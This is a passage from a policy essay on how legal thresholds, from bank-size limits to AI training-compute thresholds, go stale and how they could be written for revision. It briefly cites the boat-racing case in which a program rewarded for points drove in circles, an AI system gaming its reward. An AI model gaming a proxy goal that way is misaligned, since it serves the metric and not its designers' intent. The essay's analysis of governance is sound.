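SVB's failure did not bring the threshold back down. Michelle Bowman, who voted for the 2019 changes and now leads the Fed's bank supervision, had wanted an outside review since 2023. She said in a speech that year that the internal reviews had not reached consistent conclusions (ABA Banking Journal, *Fed's Bowman seeks third-party review of bank failure response*, 2023). In March 2026 she announced that the Fed had hired a firm to do the outside review, and called the episode "a failure of supervision and a failure of bank management" (Schroeder, *Fed's Bowman says new external review of Silicon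 Valley Bank failure underway*, 2026).

A June letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) criticized the new review, pointing out that the firm appeared to have close ties to Randal Quarles, who had designed the 2019 changes. The 2023 review wasn't independent either, because the Fed was judging itself. Bowman told Congress in December that the new review found that supervisors had failed to act on SVB's weaknesses, as EconoTimes' *Fed's Bowman details bank supervision overhaul after SVB failure* (2026) reported. That agrees with two of the four causes the Fed gave in 2023, but it doesn't settle whether the fourth was right.

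The thresholds look set to rise again. In October, Berry reported that the Fed planned to let banks grow bigger before tougher standards apply (*Fed's Bowman unveils major overhaul of its bank supervision*, 2026). Banks also hope that regulators will index the thresholds to economic growth (Bautzer, *Fed to move tailored-capital goalposts soon, says Bowman*, 2026).

The starting figure of an indexed threshold matters more than the formula. If Congress had indexed the $50 billion threshold to the size of the economy from 2010 onward, the threshold would have reached about $69 billion in 2018 and $90 billion when SVB failed, far below SVB's size. If Congress had indexed the $250 billion threshold from 2018, it would have been above $300 billion by the time SVB failed. Raising the threshold fivefold at once did much more to exempt banks than indexing would have.

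### How a proxy stops working

*The Governance Misspecification Problem*, from the Institute for Law & AI, explains in general terms why such limits go wrong. The term comes from AI research, where "misspecification" means giving a system a goal that differs from what its designers wanted. OpenAI once rewarded a program for points in a boat-racing game, expecting it to win races, but the program drove in circles collecting points. Legislators make a similar mistake when they base a rule on a proxy that stops serving the rule's purpose.

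According to the paper, an imperfect proxy can be acceptable. A speed limit, for example, is much easier to follow and enforce than an order to drive safely. A proxy becomes a problem when it covers far too little or far too much, and new technology can cause either.

The Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 required a royalty on digital recording devices, but it defined them too narrowly. Congress expected people to copy music on digital tape recorders, and the definition left out music stored on computer hard drives. In 1999 an appeals court held that the Rio, an early MP3 player, was exempt because it copied from a hard drive. The judges acknowledged that this would "effectively eviscerate the Act". Digital tape recorders never caught on, and Congress did not extend the royalty to MP3 players even after they became popular.

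Nevada's 2011 law on driverless cars defined an autonomous vehicle so broadly that it covered ordinary new cars with automatic collision avoidance. Legislators soon repealed the law and wrote a narrower definition. In a 1967 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to place nuclear weapons in orbit, but the Soviet Union developed missiles that would enter an orbital path and come down before completing a circuit. It took the two governments until 1979 to agree on wording that covered these missiles.

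Courts sometimes fix a law themselves by reinterpreting its words. Read literally, a federal computer crime law made it a crime to break an employer's rules on personal internet use, until judges narrowed the phrase "exceeds authorized access". Judges have much less room to reinterpret numbers. In the greenhouse gas case, the Supreme Court couldn't read 250 tons as 100,000, so it got a workable result only by reinterpreting the words next to the number.

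The paper predicts that a compute threshold will soon cover both too much and too little, as has happened to the 10^25 figure. Its remedies include using fewer proxies, stating the purpose in the text, reviewing regularly and updating faster. It acknowledges that agencies often treat required reviews as a formality.

### What went with revision?

| Threshold | Who could change it | What they had to show | Schedule or index | Result |
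|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workplace chemicals | OSHA | Significant risk and feasibility, chemical by chemical | None | Mostly unchanged since 1971 |
| Clean Air Act permits | Congress | Nothing beyond winning a vote | None | Unchanged; a court narrowed their scope |
| Merger notices | Congress, then a formula | Nothing, once indexed | Yearly index since 2005 | Changes every year |
| Outdoor air quality | EPA | Evidence about health, without regard to cost | Review every five years | Mostly tightened, often late |
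| Recombinant DNA | NIH | Consultation with experts and the public | None | Loosened within three years |
| Bank size | Congress | Nothing beyond winning a vote | None | Raised fivefold after eight years |

Comparing these six cases can help rule out simple explanations, but it can't prove which of these features causes revision. The cases are all American and were picked partly because their outcomes were already known, so a different selection might have shown another pattern. The features also tend to occur together. Frequent revision doesn't guarantee success, as the banks show.

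A limit's legal form seems to affect the size of its revisions more than whether they happen. Congress raised both the bank and the merger thresholds, even though they were set in statute, while OSHA, an agency with explicit power to set limits, has been unable to change most of its own. Congress left the merger threshold alone for 24 years and then more than tripled it. Indexing has since changed it by a few percent in most years.

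The burden of proof explains more of the difference. OSHA and EPA both set health limits for chemicals in air, and companies have sued both. OSHA has to show that each new limit is feasible for each industry, while EPA may not consider cost when it sets limits for outdoor air. EPA has revised its limits many times. But this comparison doesn't isolate the burden of proof, because EPA has only six common pollutants to review and OSHA has hundreds of chemicals.

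A fixed review schedule helped only when somebody could enforce it. EPA ignored the deadline for reviewing its lead limit for decades, until an environmental group went to court. But nobody can sue the legislature for ignoring the yearly recommendations under SB 53.

Organized interests may matter most, because they usually push in one direction. Banks, computer makers and merging companies wanted higher thresholds and eventually got them. Unions and health professionals supported workers exposed to chemicals, but the limits of 1971 still apply. Even the failure of SVB, one of the largest bank failures in American history, did not lead to a lower threshold for banks. Air quality is the main exception, and there the law gave health and environmental groups a way to force a decision.

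Compute thresholds can have the same imbalance. A company with an unremarkable model above 10^25 has good reason to complain, and France and Germany have complained on behalf of their companies. Few developers benefit from pointing out that their strong models fall below 10^26. Sam McCandlish pointed this out about Claude, but Anthropic was arguing for a lower threshold at the time.

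## How could AI thresholds be written so that they can be revised?

Legislators have to decide whether a compute threshold should rise or fall over time before they choose how to update it. If a law is aimed at the few leading developers, its threshold should rise as training runs grow, or the law will gradually cover companies far behind them. But developers keep getting the same abilities from less compute, so a law aimed at a fixed level of danger should lower its threshold. Bommasani and colleagues advised California to start from a law's purpose and choose the threshold to match.

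### Raising or lowering the figure

The White House's October 2023 order set a fixed threshold of 10^26 operations, but it could have used a formula instead. A threshold that followed the largest training runs would be 10^26 × 4^t after t years, if their compute grows fourfold each year. A threshold that followed a fixed level of ability would be 10^26 / 3^t, if the compute needed to reach that level falls to a third each year.

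| October | Raised fourfold a year | Lowered threefold a year | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10^26 | 10^26 | 1 |
| 2024 | 4 × 10^26 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 12 |
| 2025 | 1.6 × 10^27 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 144 |
| 2026 | 6.4 × 10^27 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 1,728 |

The gap grows twelvefold each year (4 × 3 = 12), so a legislature that wants both things needs two thresholds or a second kind of test.

The rising formula is much easier to get right than the falling one. If training compute grew fivefold a year and the law assumed fourfold, the threshold would be too low by a factor of about 2 after three years. Estimates of efficiency gains, which the falling formula depends on, vary far more than estimates of compute growth, so legislators could reasonably put only the rising formula in a statute.

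The starting figure also matters. The thresholds in the rising column stay several times above any existing model, as the White House's original threshold was, so they would still cover almost nobody. A state that wants to cover the leading developers should start from a figure their models have already passed. If California had raised its 10^26 threshold fourfold a year since Newsom signed SB 53, it would now be about 5 × 10^26, roughly half the compute used to train the largest models.

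### Comparing models with the best of their time

A definition can also follow the frontier without a formula. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body funded by its member companies, uses one to decide who can join. Its *Our mission* defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms every other model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months, on ordinary benchmarks or on tests of dangerous abilities. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar definition for deciding which developers need outside auditors. It includes any general-purpose model or system no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of benchmarks. A "system" includes the software around a model, such as the tools it can use.

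If the best model's score on an index rose from 130 to 160 over the past year, any model above 130 is at the frontier, and older ones drop out without a vote. But if progress had slowed and the best score had risen only from 158 to 160, a model would need more than 158 to count, and a model at 150 would be excluded despite being just as capable as in the first case. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They also point out that a model trained on specialised data might be dangerous in one field and still do badly on general benchmarks, and they suggest separate thresholds for particular risks.

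A more basic weakness of relative definitions is that a model leaves the category when other models improve, even though it is no safer than before. This is acceptable for a rule that requires companies to publish facts about new models, but it is a poor way to decide when a company can stop guarding a model that could help someone make a weapon.

*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes a variation, based on what regulators know, that avoids this. The US Toxic Substances Control Act treats any chemical missing from an official list as new, and a manufacturer needs permission to make a new one. Similarly, a model could count as frontier until regulators understood its risks. Someone would still have to decide when regulators understood those risks well enough.

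Regulators can also set a compute threshold relative to the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning call this a "frontier-connected" threshold, and their version covers models trained with at least a tenth of that run's compute. A developer could not tell whether its next model was covered without knowing how much compute its rivals had used, which they often keep secret. One company could also change everyone else's duties, since a single run of 10^28 operations would immediately raise the threshold to 10^27. A regulator could address both problems by collecting developers' compute totals in confidence and announcing one threshold each January.

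### Regulating companies instead of models

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose regulating companies instead of sorting models. Their sample text covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Only spending on broadly capable models counts, so a bank that spends heavily on fraud detection would be exempt.

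They argue that compute thresholds look precise but depend on many choices about what to count and how. A training run may fail halfway and restart from a saved copy, and a law has to specify whether the repeated work counts. Future models may keep learning after release. A large model may discover a more efficient design that its developer then uses to train a small model. If states settle such questions differently, the same model could be above the threshold in one state and below it in another.

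The choices about what to count can change the total substantially. Suppose a developer uses 5 × 10^25 operations for its final training run, 2 × 10^25 for versions it abandoned and 4 × 10^25 to generate training data with another model. The total is 5 × 10^25 if the rules count only the final run and 1.1 × 10^26 if they count all three, and only the second is above the American threshold. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) warns that leaving out repeated computations and discarded branches would let developers keep much of their work away from regulators.

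Some dangers also have little to do with any one model. A rival government might steal a secret training method, or an employee might sabotage the company's safety systems. Rules for companies can cover these cases, and such rules avoid the question of when an updated model counts as a new one. The company can report at regular intervals on everything it is training or running, and again before any decision that would greatly increase capability or risk.

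Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers with banks and insurers. American law often regulates the whole firm in these industries, because its products change quickly and a failure inside the firm can suddenly make a safe product risky. But regulators approve drugs one at a time, since a pill usually can't become more dangerous after it leaves the factory. AI developers seem closer to banks because they keep changing their models and safeguards after release.

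A spending threshold should need fewer updates than a compute threshold, because the list of leading companies changes more slowly than the list of leading models. It would still need some, because a fixed $1 billion threshold will cover more companies as AI budgets grow, just as the $15 million merger threshold came to cover more deals.

A company might try to escape a threshold by dividing its research among several subsidiaries. In banking and labor law, courts and regulators already treat businesses under common control as one. A sham division would also be easy to spot because there are so few frontier developers.

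The objection that company rules miss dangerous models from small developers is harder to answer. Bommasani and colleagues cautioned against general company-level thresholds partly because DeepSeek had shown that a fairly small company could build a very influential model. Their warning applies mostly to measures like the number of employees. AI spending is a better-targeted measure, but an efficient developer could still stay under $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer for a world in which dangerous abilities spread well behind the frontier, though they think the leading companies would need special rules even then.

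They also discuss hybrid thresholds, such as covering all of a company's risky activities once it has trained one model above 10^26 operations and spends a certain amount each year. SB 53's heavier duties already work partly like this, but they use revenue instead of spending.

### Filtering by compute, then testing

Another design still uses compute, but only to decide which models take capability tests. The test results then decide the developer's duties. Arnold and Bernardo (2025) recommended this approach, which Heim and Koessler had favored, in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, their comments for the Institute for Law & AI on an early version of the California report. They argued that compute is good enough for choosing which models to test because, at any given level of inference compute, the model with more training usually does better.

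The filter has to be low enough to catch dangerous models but high enough that testers can keep up. Kumar and Manning's forecasts imply an average of 37 new models a year above 10^25 FLOP through 2028. A filter set at a tenth of the largest training run would send testers about 15 a year, with a 90% interval of 6 to 35, but it would be more likely to miss small reasoning models.

Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that developers have a reason not to look for dangerous abilities if finding one brings new duties. A two-stage rule largely removes the choice not to look, especially if outsiders run the tests, because it requires tests for every model that passes the filter. Microsoft, which both trains models and rents out computers for training them, proposes mandatory government testing of "frontier-defining" models before release in its white paper *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026).

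Microsoft would exempt open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, from the safety law it seeks, to protect smaller developers from rules they can't meet (Constantin, 2026, *Microsoft says 'AI is slipping beyond our control', seeks a safety law*). This exemption is hard to defend for a strong open model because its developer can't recall it once people have copies. Testing it before release therefore matters more than testing a closed model. If the government runs the test, it can also pay most of the cost.

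The second stage can remove duties as well as add them. Arnold and Bernardo suggest exempting a model from some duties if, after months of use, it has not materially added to a particular risk. Regulators could then correct for a threshold that covers too many models without changing the threshold itself.

### Duties when someone uses a model

Since extra computation at the time of use can make up for a smaller training run, a law could also impose duties based on that computation. Ansari examined 20 ways of doing this, grouped into monitoring use, verifying what a company is running and enforcing limits. The basic technology for 15 of them is already in commercial use. For example, cloud companies could check the identity of large customers and keep records of what they run.

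This is difficult to turn into a threshold. If a model uses 10^11 parameters for each token, a 1,000-token answer takes about 2 × 10^14 operations. An attacker who uses a thousand times the usual computation on one question therefore uses 2 × 10^17 operations. A business that serves ten million ordinary answers a day uses 2 × 10^21, ten thousand times as much. The business would exceed a limit on each customer's total long before the attacker did. Regulators would need to look at the computation used for a single task, which means watching more closely what people ask.

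Ansari recognizes the privacy problem and two others. The methods mostly depend on a cooperative company running the model, and none is adequate against a capable government that runs one itself. People who download an open model can also remove its built-in safeguards by fine-tuning it. Duties that apply when a model is used could therefore supplement training thresholds for commercial services, but they would do little about models running on private machines.

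### Leaving the definition to a technical agency

Legislators could also let experts choose among these designs. The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to assign the definition to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office that tests AI models. CAISI would write a definition based on dangerous capabilities and update it regularly, consulting companies each time.

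An agency could change what a threshold measures as well as its value, which no formula can do. It is less certain that CAISI could do this. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues reported that Britain's AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, and that CAISI had substantially less. A definition based on capabilities would need constant testing, so Congress would have to provide funding when it assigned the task.

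### Four routes to a new figure

Whichever definition legislators choose, they also have to decide how it can be revised. The methods of revision differ most in what happens if everyone is too busy or too divided to act.

| Route | How the figure changes | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| Indexing | By a formula in the law | It keeps changing |
| Scheduled review with a default | An official proposes a figure by a set date | The proposal takes effect |
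| Expiry date | Legislators renew or replace it | It lapses |
| Delegated power | An agency amends it under stated criteria | It stays the same |

Indexing suits a threshold meant to follow the largest training runs. The merger threshold follows an economic statistic that the government already publishes, but there is no official figure for training compute. A law would therefore have to fix the growth rate in advance or require developers to report their totals. If it fixed the rate at fourfold a year and growth then stopped, the threshold would be 64 times too high after three years.

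A review is more likely to change a threshold if its recommendation takes effect by default. Most current arrangements keep the old number if nobody acts. Under SB 1047, if the state agency had failed to set a new compute threshold by January 2027, the original would have stayed in force until it did. Under SB 53, the threshold also stays the same if legislators ignore the yearly recommendations. California could reverse this by letting each recommendation take effect after six months unless legislators passed a bill rejecting it. Nobody would then have to sue to get a decision, as an environmental group did over the limit for lead.

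Expiry dates force a decision but give an advantage to people who want no rule, since they only have to block the renewal. A safer law would let only the threshold figure expire. It could name a fallback that most of those involved would dislike, such as a much lower threshold for developers of any size. Companies and safety advocates would then both have a reason to agree on something better before the deadline.

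Delegating the power to revise thresholds is the most adaptable route, and its success depends on the criteria for using that power. Arnold and Bernardo give three reasons why legislators hesitate to delegate: companies may face sudden changes, the agency may overreach, and it may lack the skill to choose well. They propose that the law name a competent body, give it access to experts, and specify what evidence it must consider and when it must conduct reviews. A purpose clause would limit the body's power, for instance by allowing updates to cover only "the most advanced models to date in at least one domain" and models that materially increase a named risk.

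In August 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wrote that the Trump administration was regularly preventing the release of frontier models "based on unspecified criteria" (ARI 2026). Unspecified criteria give officials the most flexibility, but a company can't prepare for a test it doesn't know about, and outsiders can't tell whether officials are treating competitors alike.

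Microsoft suggests making the duties adjustable too. Congress would authorize a series of measures in advance, starting with demands for information and testing and escalating up to limits on a company's access to computing power. A mistake in the threshold would then be less serious, because crossing it would at first bring only the mildest measures.

### The case for leaving a figure alone

Developers need to know their duties before they start training, because some precautions, such as guarding the parameters or documenting the data, have to be in place from the beginning. Bommasani and colleagues point out that rules about training data make little sense if a developer learns only after release that the rules apply to it. Investors care too, because a start-up raising money for a $10 million training run has to know whether it will also need a compliance department.

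Even Brundage and colleagues, who define frontier AI by capability because it is closer to risk, concede that compute, revenue and spending are easier to administer and more predictable for companies. A stable figure also avoids a yearly round of lobbying.

Most of this is an argument for advance notice, which a changing threshold can provide. With an index, a developer would know today what the figure will be in 2028. An agency could apply each new figure only to training runs that begin at least six months later. A two-stage rule is less predictable, but a developer would at least know before training that its model would have to take the tests.

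A fixed number also provides less certainty than it seems to. Developers may not know which operations count toward it, and a number that has become obviously outdated can change abruptly after a scandal. California's definition of an incident seemed settled until July 2026, but by November the state was proposing to rewrite it.

### What can go wrong with flexibility

Companies have more staff, data and money than the officials who would revise a threshold, so they may end up steering the revisions. This danger is greatest if the industry writes its own rules. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, reports that the executive branch is considering a self-regulatory organization for AI. Its rules would be legally binding on all frontier developers, and a government agency would supervise it. The article argues that careful design can limit industry control, since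 members could appeal the organization's decisions to the agency and then to federal court. Appeals protect a company that finds a rule too strict, but they help the public less if a rule is too weak and no member has a reason to complain.

Rules that are easy to change are also easy to weaken. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* reports that each of the three leading developers has retreated from its own safety commitments or worked around them in the past two years, with no outside standard to stop it. An agency under pressure from a president or a large industry might do the same. Legislators could limit the damage by capping how far an agency can move a threshold in one year. A tenfold cap would let the threshold keep up with the largest training runs but stop officials from exempting the whole industry by raising it a thousandfold. Legislators could also require published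 evidence for every change, but if that requirement were too demanding, the threshold might stop being updated, as OSHA's chemical limits did.

In the United States, a federal agency normally has to publish a proposed rule, invite comments and answer them, which takes from several months to several years, according to *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*. If training compute grows fourfold a year, it increases 16-fold during a two-year rulemaking. Agencies can skip some steps for good cause, as the Commerce Department did when it waived the usual 30-day wait for its October 2023 chip rule. A company that dislikes a revision can also sue.

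Courts have also become less willing to accept an agency's reading of an unclear law. In 2010 the Energy Department decided that "small electric motors" included motors of up to 3 horsepower. Manufacturers sued, arguing that anything above 1 horsepower was not small. The department won because judges then had to accept an agency's interpretation of an ambiguous term if it was reasonable. The Supreme Court ended that rule in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* in 2024, so an agency that interpreted "frontier model" too broadly today would be more likely to lose.

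Congress can prevent most such disputes by giving the agency explicit power to define the term. It should also specify that the agency may replace the measure, because permission to adjust a compute threshold might not cover a switch to another measure. A very broad grant of power is legally risky, since the Supreme Court has become more suspicious of agencies deciding major questions without clear instructions. Stating a purpose and listing criteria would make the rule easier to defend in court, as well as reassuring companies.

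### One model under three designs

A hypothetical company spends $3 billion a year on AI research and has just trained a reasoning model with 5 × 10^25 operations, its largest so far. The company is not a frontier developer under SB 53, because the model took too little computation to train, but under the EU AI Act the same model is presumed to pose a systemic risk. The table applies three of the alternatives to this company and to a start-up that spends $200 million a year and has trained an identical model.

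| Design | Large company | Start-up |
|---|---|---|
| Within a factor of ten of the largest training run | Probably not covered | Probably not covered |
| More than $1 billion a year on AI research | Covered | Not covered |
| Filter at 10^25 operations, then capability tests | Tested; duties depend on the results | Tested; duties depend on the results |

It is uncertain whether the model meets the relative threshold, because nobody outside the companies knows the size of the largest run. If that run used about 10^27 operations, as David Sacks's figure suggests, the threshold is 10^26 and the model is below it. If it used 5 × 10^26, the largest figure in Epoch AI's records, the model is exactly at the threshold. In December 2023 the model would clearly have been above the threshold, because a run of its size would have equaled the largest then known.

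Of the three rules, only the spending rule settles the large company's position before training, however the operations are counted. It also treats the large company's model differently from an identical one made by the start-up, which is reasonable if the main worry is how a powerful company conducts its research. If the worry is that someone will use the model to design a virus, the start-up's model is just as dangerous, and only the two-stage rule would require it to be tested.
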